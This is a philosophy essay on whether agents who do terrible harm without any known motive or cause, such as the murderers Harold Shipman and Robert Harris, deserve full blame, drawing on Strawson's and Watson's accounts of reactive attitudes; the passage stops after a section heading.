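# Moral responsibility when nothing known explains why an agent does harm

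## What does "responsible" and "no known explanation" mean?

A person is morally responsible for an act when their relation to it makes it appropriate to praise or blame them. Philosophers have mostly studied blame, especially the facts that reduce or cancel it, such as ignorance, compulsion, immaturity and mental illness. Some people do terrible harm although nobody can find any such fact about them, or any motive. Whether they deserve full blame depends a good deal on what "responsible" means and on what kind of explanation is missing.

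Suppose that two men, Alan and Martin, each kill several strangers over a number of years, with the same planning and calm. Alan's parents beat him throughout his childhood and then abandoned him. Martin had ordinary parents, a steady job and friends; doctors find no illness and the police find no motive. Which of them is more to blame? Many people who hear Alan's story will soften a little towards him, as readers often do towards Robert Harris, the murderer whose case the philosopher Gary Watson discussed in 1987. Martin has no such story, so he seems the worse man. But one could also think Martin is less to blame. It seems that a man with his advantages who kills for no apparent reason must have something badly wrong with him, and if he neither chose the fault nor knew of it, blaming him for it seems harsh.

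The real case closest to Martin's is probably that of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor. A public inquiry led by the High Court judge Dame Janet Smith concluded in 2002 that he had murdered at least 215 patients (Dyer, *Shipman murdered more than 200 patients, inquiry finds*). Smith's final report raised the estimate to about 250 between 1971 and 1998, according to the National Archives. Many of his patients had loved his bedside manner. After studying his life for a year, Smith admitted that she could "shed very little light" on why he killed them (Ward, *Shipman's motive may have been 'addiction to killing'*).

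### Causing harm and answering for it

Nobody doubts that Alan, Martin and Shipman caused deaths. Causal responsibility means only having brought about an outcome, so a person can be causally responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. A small child can also cause a death without being to blame.

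Watson described moral responsibility as a relation in which someone is responsible to others for something. *Holding others responsible* builds on his remark to distinguish regarding a person as a responsible agent in general from holding them responsible for a particular piece of conduct. If a sensible adult breaks a vase by accident, for example, others can regard her as a responsible agent without holding her responsible for breaking it.

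Watson also distinguished attributability from accountability, in reply to Susan Wolf. In 1990 Wolf had objected to theories on which people answer for whatever flows from their own values, their "real self". She argued that a real self may itself be the product of a traumatic childhood, and that tracing a bad act back to it is then a rather superficial kind of blame. Watson replied in 1996 that it is not superficial. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses, in Levy's summary in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, who they are and where they stand on questions of value, and that is a serious thing to learn about anybody. Watson agreed with Wolf, though, that people do something further when they make demands of one another and respond negatively when those demands aren't met. This is accountability, and it raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. *The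 Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) describes the contrast as one between being responsible and holding responsible.

So far as anyone can tell, the killings are attributable to both men. Each meant to kill, and each showed how little a stranger's life mattered to him. Alan's childhood doesn't change that, but it may affect his accountability. Watson allowed that blame might soften if "squalid circumstances" had made it overwhelmingly difficult for someone to learn respect for the standards that others hold him to. Nobody can point to such circumstances in Martin's case. Some philosophers think a single concept of responsibility underlies both of Watson's, but even they can use the distinction here, because it shows that "this was really his doing" and "we may fairly blame him for it" need separate arguments.

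### Strawson on resentment and its limits

Much current work on blame starts from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. If a man treads on someone's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but the resentment will be quite different. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses reactive attitudes. They respond to the quality of a person's will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that an act expresses. An injured person feels resentment, a bystander feels indignation on that person's behalf, and the wrongdoer may feel guilt. All three rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill.

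Strawson then asked what weakens or removes these attitudes, and he sorted the pleas people offer into two groups. Pleas in the first group, such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed", show that the injury expressed no ill will, or less than it seemed to, and leave the person's standing as a responsible adult untouched. Following Watson, philosophers call these pleas excuses. Pleas in the second group, now known as exemptions, concern the agent and not just the injury. They present the person as someone from whom others cannot reasonably demand goodwill, either temporarily ("He wasn't himself", "He was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion") or for longer ("He's only a child"). In this group Strawson also mentioned people with severe mental illness, people who act compulsively, people with no moral sense at all, and people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in the circumstances that formed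 them.

Strawson thought the civilised response to an exempt person is the objective attitude, which means seeing him as an object of treatment, training, management or policy. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness. One can fight or talk to such a person, but not quarrel or reason with him. Strawson added that people can also take this view of perfectly normal adults for a while, as a relief from the strain of involvement, as an aid to policy or from simple curiosity. So when a criminologist studies a killer such as Martin as a specimen, that doesn't show that Martin is exempt.

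Alan arguably belongs on Strawson's list, under unfortunate formative circumstances. Martin is harder to place. The closest description is of a person whose behaviour is unintelligible, perhaps even to himself, in terms of conscious purposes. But Strawson adds that unconscious purposes do make this behaviour intelligible, so he had in mind someone whose behaviour a psychoanalyst could explain, and nobody can explain Martin's.

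The absence of "nobody knows why he did it" from Strawson's list of pleas does not show that Martin is fully to blame, because the list may be incomplete. Strawson later accepted this objection when it was raised about determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Determinism was his main target in 1962. He argued that it would not make everyone ignorant, deluded or childish, and that it therefore gives no ground for suspending the reactive attitudes. Rajendra Prasad objected in 1995 that determinism might itself be a ground that Strawson had left off the list. *Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel 2022) recovers Strawson's neglected reply, in which he granted the objection.

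In the same reply, Strawson stated what he thought responsibility requires. The agent must have been able to act otherwise, by which he meant that the agent was under no overwhelming compulsion and had the resources and opportunity to do something else. Ideally, the agent also knew what he was doing and chose it in the light of his own beliefs, attitudes and preferences. (On De Mesel's reading, the reactive attitudes explain why people have a concept of responsibility, while conditions like these govern its use.) None of these conditions concerns where the agent's attitudes came from. Strawson considered the defence that helping someone "simply wasn't in his nature", and thought it more likely to strengthen a moral judgement than weaken it. By this standard, Martin is responsible if no compulsion was at work in him, but nobody can check that while his behaviour remains unexplained.

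On Watson's reading of Strawson, being responsible is to be understood through the practice of blaming, not as an independent fact that leads people to blame. If so, one could tell whether killers like Martin are responsible simply by looking at how people respond to them. Critics have replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that this would put a community's habits of blame beyond criticism. In practice, the responses also conflict. Smith called Shipman's killings a betrayal of trust "unparalleled in history", an accusation that makes sense only against someone who owed his patients better. But she also thought it possible that he had an addiction to killing, which sounds much more like a plea of compulsion.

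### Reasons, history and mechanism

"Why did he do it?" can have at least three kinds of answer. One gives the agent's reasons, the considerations he acted on. Another gives his history, the upbringing and experience that made him someone who would act on those considerations. The third gives the brain mechanism that produced the behaviour.

Knobe and Malle illustrate the difference between a reason and what lies behind it with a mother, Jessie, who punishes her son. Her reason is that he broke the window. An observer might say, perhaps correctly, that she punished him because she is a tyrant. Jessie does not reason from the premise that she is a tyrant, and is probably unaware of it, so the observer has named a factor in the causal history of her reason. This explanation stops at a trait, as does "He killed them because he is cruel." That may be true, and may even account for each killing,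 but it does not explain why he is cruel.

An act can have any one of these explanations and lack the other two. If a woman poisons her uncle for his money, her reason is clear, and few people will feel they also need to know about her childhood or her brain. Alan's history is well known, but perhaps no one, including Alan, can give a reason why he shot those particular strangers. If a drug is known to cause a craving for gambling, a doctor could give the mechanism behind a patient's sudden losses even if nothing in the patient's past suggested he would gamble and he could not say why it appealed to him. These three kinds of explanation are enough to show how ambiguous "unexplained" is, though psychologists draw finer distinctions. *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) has seven categories, including goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions.

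When people ask why someone did something, they mostly want the person's reason. In the four studies of *Grasping for Traits or Reasons?*, participants who had to explain puzzling actions overwhelmingly mentioned mental states rather than traits. That may be why "the police found no motive" so easily sounds like "there is no explanation of any kind". *The Mark of Responsibility* also connects reasons with excuses, since it treats both justification and excuse as ways of explaining one's own action rationally, directly in the case of justification and indirectly in the case of excuse. If that is right, a wrongdoer who has no intelligible reason to offer has no excuse either, and a terrible childhood or a damaged brain would have to help him in some other way, presumably as an exemption.

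Even a single request for a reason can have several answers, because every why-question contains an implicit "rather than", as Hilton (1991) points out in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*. This matters a great deal in the case of Stephen Paddock, who in October 2017 fired more than 1,000 rounds from a Las Vegas hotel room into a concert crowd, killing 58 people and then himself. After nearly a year of studying the evidence, an expert panel found "no single or clear motivating factor", according to the FBI's *Key Findings of the Behavioral Analysis Unit's Las Vegas Review Panel (LVRP)*. But the panel did explain why he picked that hotel over other sites (its tactical advantages), why he wanted to die (his declining health and finances), and, in part, why he wanted infamy (the influence of his father, a notorious bank robber). The criminologist Jack Levin, quoted in AP's *FBI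 report on Vegas massacre prompts outrage over brevity* (2019), thought that infamy was the motive, and a common one among killers.

All this partly explains why Paddock committed a massacre rather than a private suicide. It explains much less about why he did so when other ageing men with shrinking savings and disreputable fathers do not. Smith's findings on Shipman have a similar limit. She inferred from his crude forgery of his last victim's will that he needed to draw attention to himself. That need might explain why he forged the will so badly, but it hardly explains why he had been killing patients for two decades before that. For blame, the contrast with other people seems to be the important one. An unexplained disposition is a settled tendency to do harm for which nobody knows an adequate reason, history or mechanism. An adequate one would have to show why this person has the tendency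 when others in much the same position lack it.

### Unknown explanations and missing ones

A person can have a motive that nobody else knows. Smith thought that only Shipman could explain his killings, and she sent a copy of her report to his prison in the hope of a response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Number on Doctor's Toll*. Shipman had always denied his guilt, and he died in 2004 without explaining himself. The head of the FBI's Las Vegas office took a similar view of Paddock, telling AP that Paddock "didn't want people to know" his motive.

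It is easy to confuse an unknown reason with no reason. Bryan Kohberger pleaded guilty to murdering four University of Idaho students in 2022 and received four life sentences. (He has since petitioned to withdraw the plea, as Levenson, Romine and Gray (2026) report in *The latest in the legal case against Bryan Kohberger*.) The law did not require a motive to convict him. Levenson's *With no motive, Idaho killings leave everyone wondering why* reports that the prosecutor at his sentencing said he did not know why the killings happened and doubted that anyone ever would. The judge went further and said that no conceivable reason could make any sense. Taken literally, that remark rules out a good reason, and surely nothing could make such killings rational, but it leaves room for a bad reason or a private one. FBI profilers had warned the prosecutor to expect a reason with significance only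 in the perpetrator's own mind.

Saying that an act has no explanation at all is a much stronger claim than saying it has no known explanation. Someone may act on an urge, for no reason, but the urge will still have a history and a mechanism. An act with no reason, history or mechanism would have to be something like pure chance, and it is hard to see what evidence could establish that. Investigators can report only that they looked for an explanation and found none.

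The difference matters for blame because excuses and exemptions depend on facts about the wrongdoer, not on what other people know about him. If the police found Martin's diary a year after his trial and it fully explained the killing, the discovery would not change what was in his mind when he killed. It therefore could not change how blameworthy he was then, although it might well change what others could fairly say about him. The lack of an explanation could count in his favour only indirectly. It might be evidence of a hidden cause, such as a brain abnormality that neither he nor anyone else can see, or it might give the people who judge him a reason to be careful.

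It also matters whether the mystery concerns one act or a lasting disposition. One-off attacks without an evident motive are not especially rare. In the FBI's research, 21% of active shooters had no identifiable grievance, or none that anyone knew of before the attack. When a gentle person does one savage thing, it is natural to think "He wasn't himself" and to doubt whether the act is attributable to him, that is, whether it expresses anything about him at all. (Paddock is a poor example, since the panel judged his attack consistent with a lifelong lack of empathy.) That doubt doesn't apply to Shipman, because killing patients over 23 years expressed something lasting about him, whatever the explanation.

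The hard cases are people like him and Martin, who have a settled tendency to do harm and whose behaviour presumably has an explanation that nobody knows. There is little doubt that their acts are attributable to them, but it is unclear whether it is fair to hold them accountable when nobody can say why the considerations that restrain almost everyone else did not restrain them.

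## Why does Robert Harris's childhood change how we judge him?

Robert Harris differs from Martin in that people know a great deal about how he became a killer. His case therefore shows how an explanation affects blame. Gary Watson made the case famous among philosophers with his 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*, which appeared in French in 2012 as *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*.

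### The murders and the childhood

On 5 July 1978 John Mayeski and Michael Baker, two 16-year-old friends from San Diego, stopped for a fast-food lunch on their way to go fishing. Harris, 25, and his brother Daniel, 18, wanted a car for a bank robbery. Harris forced the boys at gunpoint to drive to a remote canyon. Daniel later described what happened there to Miles Corwin of the Los Angeles Times, whose 1982 report Watson quoted at length. Harris promised to leave the boys some money in the car, and they agreed to walk back to town and report it stolen. One of them wished him luck. As they walked away, Harris shot Mayeski in the back, chased Baker down a hill and shot him four times, then came back and shot Mayeski in the head.

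About 15 minutes later, Harris was eating the boys' hamburgers. When Daniel felt sick and ran to the bathroom, Harris laughed at him for being weak. Harris thought it would be fun to pose as police officers and tell the parents that their sons were dead. The brothers then robbed the bank, and the police caught them the same day. One of the arresting officers was Michael Baker's father, who did not yet know about the murders, as Craig Agule recounts in *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*. Harris had already beaten a man to death and served only two and a half years for it, according to the social psychologist Carol Tavris in *Passion's Posse Claims a Victim*.

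A court sentenced Harris to death. Some other prisoners on death row disliked him so much that they planned a small party for the day he died. He refused interviews, and told one of his sisters that he'd had his chance, had taken the road to hell and had nothing more to say. California executed him in the gas chamber at San Quentin in 1992, after more than 13 years on death row. It was the state's first execution in 25 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Long Road Ends in the Gas Chamber*.

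Corwin also described Harris's early life. His father, a violently jealous alcoholic, came home drunk one night, accused his wife of infidelity and kicked her in the stomach. She gave birth to Robert a few hours later, more than two months early. The father beat his children and sexually assaulted his daughters. Sometimes he loaded his rifle, told the children to run, and went "hunting" for them, according to The Seattle Times' *Man Facing Execution Was Born And Raised In Chamber Of Horrors* (1990). Robert's mother came to blame him for her suffering. When he tried to touch her, she pushed him away or hit him, and once she bloodied his nose. She abandoned him when he was 14. He spent most of his remaining teenage years in custody, where, according to his sister Barbara, he was raped several times and slashed his wrists twice.

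Barbara remembered him as the most sensitive of the nine children, a boy who at ten cried when Bambi's mother died. As a man he tortured cats and dogs and laughed about it. He probably changed a little less than this suggests, since a probation officer who remembered Robert as a ten-year-old told The Seattle Times that his first trouble with the law was for killing neighbourhood cats. Still, it is hard to feel exactly the same about Harris after reading the whole story as after reading only about the murders.

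### Blame as moral address

To explain this change, Watson first had to fill a gap in Strawson's theory. If resentment is a response to ill will, it isn't obvious why anyone should be exempt from it, since a small child can be spiteful and a psychotic person can be hostile. Strawson said that people suspend the demand for goodwill in such cases, but he did not really explain why. His rivals could say that people suspend it because the behaviour is determined or because blame would do no good, but Strawson wanted to rely on neither explanation.

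Watson proposed instead that blame is a form of moral address. To resent someone is to complain of him and demand something of him, even if only silently, and a demand makes sense only if the person can understand it. A two-year-old who bites her brother has no idea of reasonable regard for other people, so there is little sense in demanding it of her. Scolding her may well work, but only as training, because she can't yet understand the moral demand. Watson explained in a similar way why stress can weaken the case for blame. If a man snaps at a friend in the week he loses his job, there is much less point in resenting him, because he too would reject what he did once he was himself again.

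A person must understand blame to some degree to be a proper target of it. That can't include obedience, because people only blame those who have disobeyed. Requiring the person to share the blamer's values, or be able to come to share them, would absurdly exempt people for being extremely evil. The philosopher Lawrence Stern had suggested in 1974 that people normally believe anyone they morally disapprove of meets this requirement, and he thought of the reactive attitudes as invitations to dialogue. Watson wrote that Harris would have met such an invitation with "icy silence" or "murderous contempt". Under this requirement, Harris would be exempt from blame for murdering two boys and laughing about it because he was so thoroughly bad, while a shoplifter with a guilty conscience would still be to blame for shoplifting.

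Watson rejected this conclusion, replying that "not all communication is dialogue". Harris's refusal to talk communicated his rejection of the moral community, and it makes people more indignant with him. Unlike the two-year-old, Harris understood the demand and rejected it. Watson therefore dropped the requirement that the hearer be a possible partner in dialogue. In a case like this, blame can only be denunciation, with no hope of a proper answer.

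### Whether anyone could reach Harris

Michael McKenna argued in *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998) that Strawson's theory does not lead to the paradox even if blame is a form of address. As Robert Wallace sets out the argument in *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil* (2019), a person needs only the capacity to take part in the moral community, and Harris must have had it because he had to understand the community's values to mock them.

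The details of the crime support McKenna. Nobody would find it funny to announce a boy's death to his parents without some idea of what the news would mean to them. Agule adds that Harris's attempts to evade capture show he knew others would see his acts as deeply wrong. McKenna has also compared moral understanding to competence in a language, and on that comparison Harris was like a fluent speaker who used the language only for insults.

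Watson also thought that Harris understood moral demands, so he and McKenna disagree less than they may seem to. But McKenna needs to show that Harris was morally responsive, meaning that he could both understand moral demands and act on them. Harris's mocking jokes are evidence only that he understood the demands. Someone might know exactly what a demand means and still be unable to act on it.

The best evidence that Harris could do more than understand comes from the end of his life. In 1990 he told a radio station that he had changed in prison into a "very caring human being", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Harris Describes Himself as 'Caring Human Being'* (1990). He had an obvious reason to say so while facing execution, but moments before he died he also mouthed "I'm sorry" to the father of one of the victims, when it could hardly help him. Watson reported this in a later postscript,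 which Wallace quotes, and concluded that Harris "was one of us". He wrote that Harris had either remained capable of friendship and remorse or become capable of them again. The difference matters a great deal for blame, because Harris could probably have responded to moral demands in 1978 if he had never lost the capacity, but perhaps not if he only recovered it in prison.

Wallace agrees with McKenna that Harris was blameworthy, but thinks it also made sense to stop addressing him. He imagines a boy called Charles who keeps cheating at baseball. The other children call him out, but he doesn't care, and eventually they stop penalising him and don't let him play. They exclude him because he can follow the rules and won't, not because they think he is too young or confused for the rules to apply to him. Wallace thinks people may exclude Harris in much the same way, without exempting him from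 moral demands. This is a good reply to the paradox, because it can be fair to demand something of a person even when it is pointless to go on demanding it.

Wallace also argues that the emotion behind such exclusion is moral disgust, which he would add to Strawson's reactive attitudes. This part of his view is less convincing. He admits that people have often felt disgust towards immigrants and others who had done nothing to deserve it. He also describes experiments by the psychologists Jones and Fitness, in which easily disgusted people judged crime suspects more likely to be guilty and recommended longer sentences. He concludes that disgust should be a last resort, and that exclusion should come in degrees. But disgust doesn't seem necessary to explain the example of Charles, because the other children might simply be tired of him.

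One could also escape the paradox by denying that blame needs a hearer. Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson: Strawsonian*, argues that moral address is typical of blame but not essential to it. In his example, a coffee shop owner watches a rival next door ruin his own business through bad decisions. She holds him responsible for the failure, although she never wanted him to do better or felt inclined to urge him to. A defender of Watson could answer that running a coffee shop badly is not a moral wrong, so the example does not involve moral responsibility. But people also blame the dead, which is harder to explain away. Many people blame Shipman, who died in 2004. Perhaps they imagine addressing him, but if an imagined hearer is enough, Harris's icy silence was no obstacle to blaming him either.

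### "No wonder!"

None of this explains why Harris's childhood matters. Richard Holton, in his lecture notes *Free Will XI*, objects that whether others can meaningfully communicate with someone depends on how he is now, and that how he became that way doesn't seem relevant. Suppose Harris and Martin understand a complaint equally well and are equally indifferent to it. If blame is only a way of addressing someone, they are equally open to it, yet people soften toward Harris when they learn his story.

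Watson saw this difficulty himself. He considered the suggestion that the childhood is evidence of an incapacity for ordinary human relations. But the murders were already ample evidence of that, and they didn't soften anyone. (Doctors later attributed several medical conditions to Harris, but Watson's essay does not mention them, and its readers soften anyway.)

Incompatibilists, who think that nobody can be responsible if determinism is true, explain the change in our judgment by saying that the story shows Harris was the inevitable product of his circumstances, and that people rightly stop blaming him once they see this. Watson gave two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, people do not stop blaming Harris when they hear about his childhood, but become ambivalent. Second, people find it unsurprising that he became a murderer, but they don't think it was inevitable, and nothing in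 the story shows that it was. All nine children suffered terribly, but according to Barbara most of them managed to lead fairly normal lives.

Holton wonders whether incompatibilists could put their point in terms of causation instead. A childhood can cause cruelty without making it inevitable, just as smoking can cause cancer in someone who might have escaped it. The suggestion is reasonable, and some theories of responsibility do make an agent's history matter in its own right, but it doesn't explain the reaction to Harris very well. People seem to soften towards Harris because he suffered. Nobody softens towards a swindler on learning that a happy, indulgent childhood gave him the confidence to cheat people, although that childhood helped cause the cheating.

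Watson's own explanation relies on this suffering. The story makes people see Harris as a victim, and their sympathy for the boy conflicts with their indignation at the man. No single response fits his whole life. His sisters felt the conflict especially strongly. Barbara, who had a 16-year-old son, said she would do anything to avenge her son if someone killed him. But she remembered her brother as a little boy asking for a kind word, and could not say she wanted him to die. Another sister said she would have supported the execution without hesitation if she had not known his past so well. Agule notes that even Pete Wilson, the governor of California, expressed great compassion for "Robert Harris the child" while refusing him clemency.

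Agule thinks philosophers have been too quick to take this sympathy as a sign that Harris was less to blame. Harris is the standard example of a bad-history case, a wrongdoer who seems responsible but had a terrible past, and philosophers usually ask how much that past reduced his responsibility. The answer might be very hard to find, but it would be a single verdict, so anyone who reached it should stop feeling torn. Yet people still feel torn even when they are confident that Harris was blameworthy. Agule's explanation is that blame and sympathy can both be fitting, and that they dispose people to treat the same man in conflicting ways.

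A simpler case supports him. Suppose a woman discovers that a friend stole money from her last year, and on the same day the friend's mother dies. The woman would find it hard to stay angry, and it would probably be cruel to bring up the money, but the death came too late to affect how far her friend was to blame for the theft. Harris's misfortunes came before his crimes, so they may have damaged his capacity to respond to moral demands as well as arousing our sympathy. But our sympathy is not evidence of that damage. Tavris, writing just after the execution, complained that both sides of the public argument confused understanding behaviour with excusing it. Some people refused to ask what had made Harris violent because they sympathised with his victims, while others felt obliged to forgive whatever they could explain.

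### The thought of having been in his place

If cruelty like Harris's is an understandable response to a childhood like his, readers may also wonder whether they would have turned out the same in his place. Watson described this reaction as an "ontological shudder" and the thought "I too am a potential evildoer". Most people like to think that their decency doesn't depend on their upbringing. Readers who had better childhoods did nothing to earn them, so they may feel less entitled to judge him.

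McKenna replied, according to Wallace, that a decent person could not now become like Harris. This is probably true of many adults, but the worry is about what they would have become if they had grown up in his house. Watson himself raised a better doubt. Someone given Harris's genes as well as his upbringing might not have been the same person, in which case "if I had been exactly like him" makes no sense. And someone with different genes might have come through the same upbringing without becoming cruel. So nobody can be sure that they would have become a killer, but few people can rule it out, which is enough to make them uneasy.

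It is less clear how this unease should affect blame. A habitual liar may feel he has no business blaming someone else for lying, but that doesn't make the other person's lie any better. Similarly, a reader's good luck might affect his standing to blame Harris without making Harris less blameworthy. Watson thought a follower of Strawson would find this distinction hard to maintain if the problem applied to everybody. If being blameworthy is just being a proper target of resentment, and no human being is in a position to resent anyone, then nobody seems to be blameworthy. He also pointed out that people know very little about the histories of most of those they blame, and asked why this doesn't make them hesitate more.

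McKenna answered by separating the feelings people have from the feelings that would be appropriate. Someone might be too sorry for Harris to resent him, and still see that resentment would be appropriate. This deals well with sympathy but less well with the worry about standing, because that worry is about whether resentment would be appropriate from anyone. But McKenna also held that Harris's victims are owed blame on their behalf, and the worry looks much weaker when applied to that blame. It would be very strange to tell Michael Baker's father that he was in no position to blame his son's murderer because he might have turned out the same way himself.

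## Does the lack of an explanation show that a cruel agent could not respond to morality?

Martin, the killer with ordinary parents and no known motive, may have a stronger defence than Harris did, even though Martin had no terrible childhood. If nothing in his life explains his cruelty, perhaps a hidden cause does, and perhaps that cause also took away his capacity to respond to moral demands. He would then be exempt from blame, whereas Harris's childhood only made people ambivalent about blaming him.

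Watson's 1987 essay contains some of the materials for this defence. Watson noticed that many of Strawson's exemptions seem to involve an explanation of why someone shows the ill will that people would otherwise resent. He complained that Strawson did not say how these explanations affect blame, or which kinds exempt. The essay also records how people responded to Harris, a murderer, before they had any explanation. According to a newspaper report Watson quoted, people who knew about the crimes were baffled as well as outraged, and most could not understand how a man could have so little compassion or conscience. Watson presents Harris as an obvious candidate for blame before he turns to Harris's childhood.

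So people readily blame wrongdoers they cannot understand, but they might be wrong to do so. A defender of Martin could argue that their bafflement is a reason to exempt him.

### The hidden-cause argument

The argument has five steps:

1. No reason or history explains Martin's cruelty.
2. So a hidden cause, such as a brain abnormality, explains it.
3. Someone whose cruelty has a hidden cause cannot answer to moral demands.
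4. Only people who can answer to moral demands are accountable for what they do.
5. So Martin is not accountable for the killings.

These steps are a reconstruction, and Watson did not set them out in this form. The first three state the suspicion that anyone with Martin's advantages who kills strangers must have something badly wrong with him. Step 4 comes from Watson's account of blame as moral address. To "answer to" a moral demand means to be morally responsive.

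Watson's account supports only the part of step 4 that requires a person to be able to understand the demand. The other part, that the person be able to act on it, seems to rest on fairness, since it is harsh to demand what someone cannot do. Philosophers dispute step 4, and some would blame even a person who could not grasp moral reasons at all, but the earlier steps are weaker.

Even if every step is true, the conclusion concerns only accountability. The killings would still be attributable to Martin.

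### From an unknown cause to a hidden defect

No investigator can establish step 1. The argument therefore has to start from the weaker premise that nobody knows of an explanation, and treat that as evidence of a hidden defect.

How strongly the lack of an explanation suggests a hidden defect depends on how likely investigators were to find each kind of explanation if it existed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 killers seem baffling at first. Ninety have a reason or history that would explain their cruelty, and ten have a brain abnormality that would. Investigators discover the reason or history in 72 of the 90 cases and the abnormality in five of the ten. Of the 23 killers who remain unexplained, five have an abnormality. That is about 22%, up from 10% of the original group, so the lack of an explanation is some evidence of a hidden defect. But most of the unexplained killers, 18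 of the 23, have an ordinary explanation that nobody discovered.

Better medical tests would make the evidence weaker still. If doctors could detect nine of the ten abnormalities, 19 killers would remain unexplained and only one of them, about 5%, would have an abnormality. So the more thoroughly doctors examine Martin without finding anything, the less likely it is that a defect explains his behaviour. His defender could reply that no existing test can detect the defect. That is possible, but the defender would need some reason to believe in such a defect beyond the fact that clean test results don't rule it out.

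Research on real killers doesn't supply an easy explanation for what they do. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *A socio-psychological profile of a child killer*, which describes research from the 1980s, remarks on the "normality" of the offenders. It adds that scientific and psychiatric evidence does not require us to conclude that most sexual murderers are mentally ill, either medically or legally. Psychiatrists of that period could have missed a subtle abnormality, and a person can have a serious defect without a recognised mental illness. But anyone who assumes that such people must be ill goes beyond what those who studied them found.

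Killing strangers is obviously abnormal in the sense that it is rare and terrible, but it doesn't follow that some part of the killer has malfunctioned. Many people assume a malfunction because they think no normal person could do such things. If Martin's killings are the only evidence of his defect, then saying that he killed because of a defect explains as little as saying that he killed because he is cruel.

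The argument seems to owe much of its appeal to a shift in the meaning of "hidden cause", from any cause that nobody can see in step 2 to a defect in step 3. On the first meaning, step 2 is almost certain, since something in Martin's brain surely produced his cruelty and nobody knows what it was. But the same is true of a nurse's habit of sitting with dying strangers. Hidden causes of this kind are everywhere and are not evidence that anything has gone wrong. Step 3 requires the hidden cause to be a defect, since nobody would say that having a cause for her kindness makes the nurse unable to answer to moral demands.

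### From a cause to an incapacity

Suppose, though, that Martin does have a defect that made him cruel. Whether he could respond to moral demands still depends on what the defect does. It might make killing exciting to him. He would then have a temptation that most people lack, as a woman with a rich uncle does, and he would be exempt only if it was too strong to resist. Or the defect might leave him unable to see why a stranger's death matters, which would directly threaten his ability to respond to moral demands. Someone who knows only that a defect caused his cruelty can't tell which effect it had.

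Watson's easier cases, the two-year-old who bites and the man who snaps after losing his job, support this point. The explanations matter because they show that the child can't yet understand the demand and that the man would himself reject what he did. A hidden cause would exempt Martin only if it made something similar true of him. He was calm when he planned the killings, so there is no sign that he would reject them in a calmer moment.

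A medical cause can seem to excuse someone even when nobody has checked what the person was capable of. The philosopher Jonathan Glover shows why this is odd in *Psychiatric Disorder and the Reactive Attitudes*. An excuse normally protects someone's character by showing that a bad act did not reflect it. Someone who pleads that a disorder has changed a person's character for the worse seems to do the opposite, by conceding that the character is now open to the criticism the act suggested. Yet when dementia makes an easygoing man stubborn and bad-tempered, or a brain tumour changes a woman's whole personality, people tend to say that it is the illness, not the person.

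This inclination probably depends on the contrast with an earlier character. Friends who knew the easygoing man for years can say that the bad-tempered one isn't really him. Nobody can say this about Martin if he has been the same since he was young, and if he killed people throughout his adult life, there may be no gentler Martin to compare him with. The contrast also bears mainly on attributability, because it gives people a reason to doubt that the man's temper expresses who he is. It gives them no reason to conclude that he can't understand a complaint about his temper, since he may understand it very well and be ashamed.

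To defend step 3, then, one would need evidence about Martin's own capacities. According to Wallace, someone who understands blame typically knows what it calls for, such as guilt and a wish to make amends, whether or not he feels them. By this test Martin probably understands moral demands, since a man with a steady job and friends must have learned when people expect an apology. On Wallace's account, the philosopher Colleen Macnamara sets a higher standard: a proper target of blame must actually have the right sort of response. Martin would fail that test if he has never felt guilty about anything, which may be the case.

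Martin's ordinary life is better evidence that he could respond to morality than the care with which he planned the killings. The planning shows reasons-responsiveness, since he recognised the risk of arrest and acted to reduce it. But someone might avoid the police just as he avoids bad weather, without thinking they are right to stop him. If Martin repaid a loan when he could have kept the money, or visited a sick friend when it was inconvenient, he presumably could act on moral demands at least some of the time. His defender might answer that the defect affects only how he sees strangers. That is possible, but many people are kind at home and brutal to outsiders, and hardly anyone thinks that this alone exempts them from responsibility.

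Even a diagnosis can leave open whether an agent could respond to morality, as it did for Harris. A psychiatrist testified at his sentencing that he had antisocial personality disorder, probably as a result of his mistreatment in childhood. The prosecutors brought in evidence about his mental condition to undermine his belated claim that he regretted the murders. Other doctors later offered evidence of fetal alcohol syndrome, post-traumatic stress disorder, head injuries and brain damage. Agule finds it easy to believe that such a past impaired Harris's moral competence as an adult, but still thinks it plausible that he could respond to reasons.

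We can roughly combine these doubts. Suppose Martin has a 22% chance of having a defect, as in the invented figures, and half of all such defects destroy moral responsiveness. He then has an 11% chance of being exempt for this reason. That might make a careful person hesitate, but it is far from showing that he could not have responded to morality.

### How the worst wrongdoers might escape

The argument would have strange consequences if it worked. Alan would be less to blame because his parents beat and abandoned him. Martin has no such history, so what he did must have a hidden cause, and he would not be to blame at all. Martin would then be less to blame than Alan, even though he had every advantage. The woman who poisons her uncle for his money would be fully to blame, because she had an ordinary childhood and everyone understands her motive. It is hard to believe that she is more to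 blame than Martin just because people can see why she did it.

This argument is hard to confine to Martin, even for people who might accept that he is a kind of natural disaster and that blame is for ordinary criminals like the poisoner. Most of Harris's siblings led fairly normal lives, so his childhood doesn't fully explain why he became a murderer. If whatever is unexplained must have a hidden cause, and hidden causes exempt people from blame, then Harris is exempt after all, and Alan probably is too. Greed doesn't fully explain the poisoner's crime either, because plenty of people would like a rich uncle's money and don't poison him for it. If nobody can say what made her different from them, the argument exempts her as well.

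Martin's defender could reply that he differs from other people much more than she does. Most people can imagine being tempted by an inheritance, but very few can imagine wanting to kill strangers over a period of years. This reply has some merit, but the defence now relies on how extreme Martin's cruelty is rather than on the fact that it is unexplained. That makes it a version of the view that people escape blame by being evil enough, which Watson thought absurd in Harris's case.

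### Watson on capacities that people fail to use

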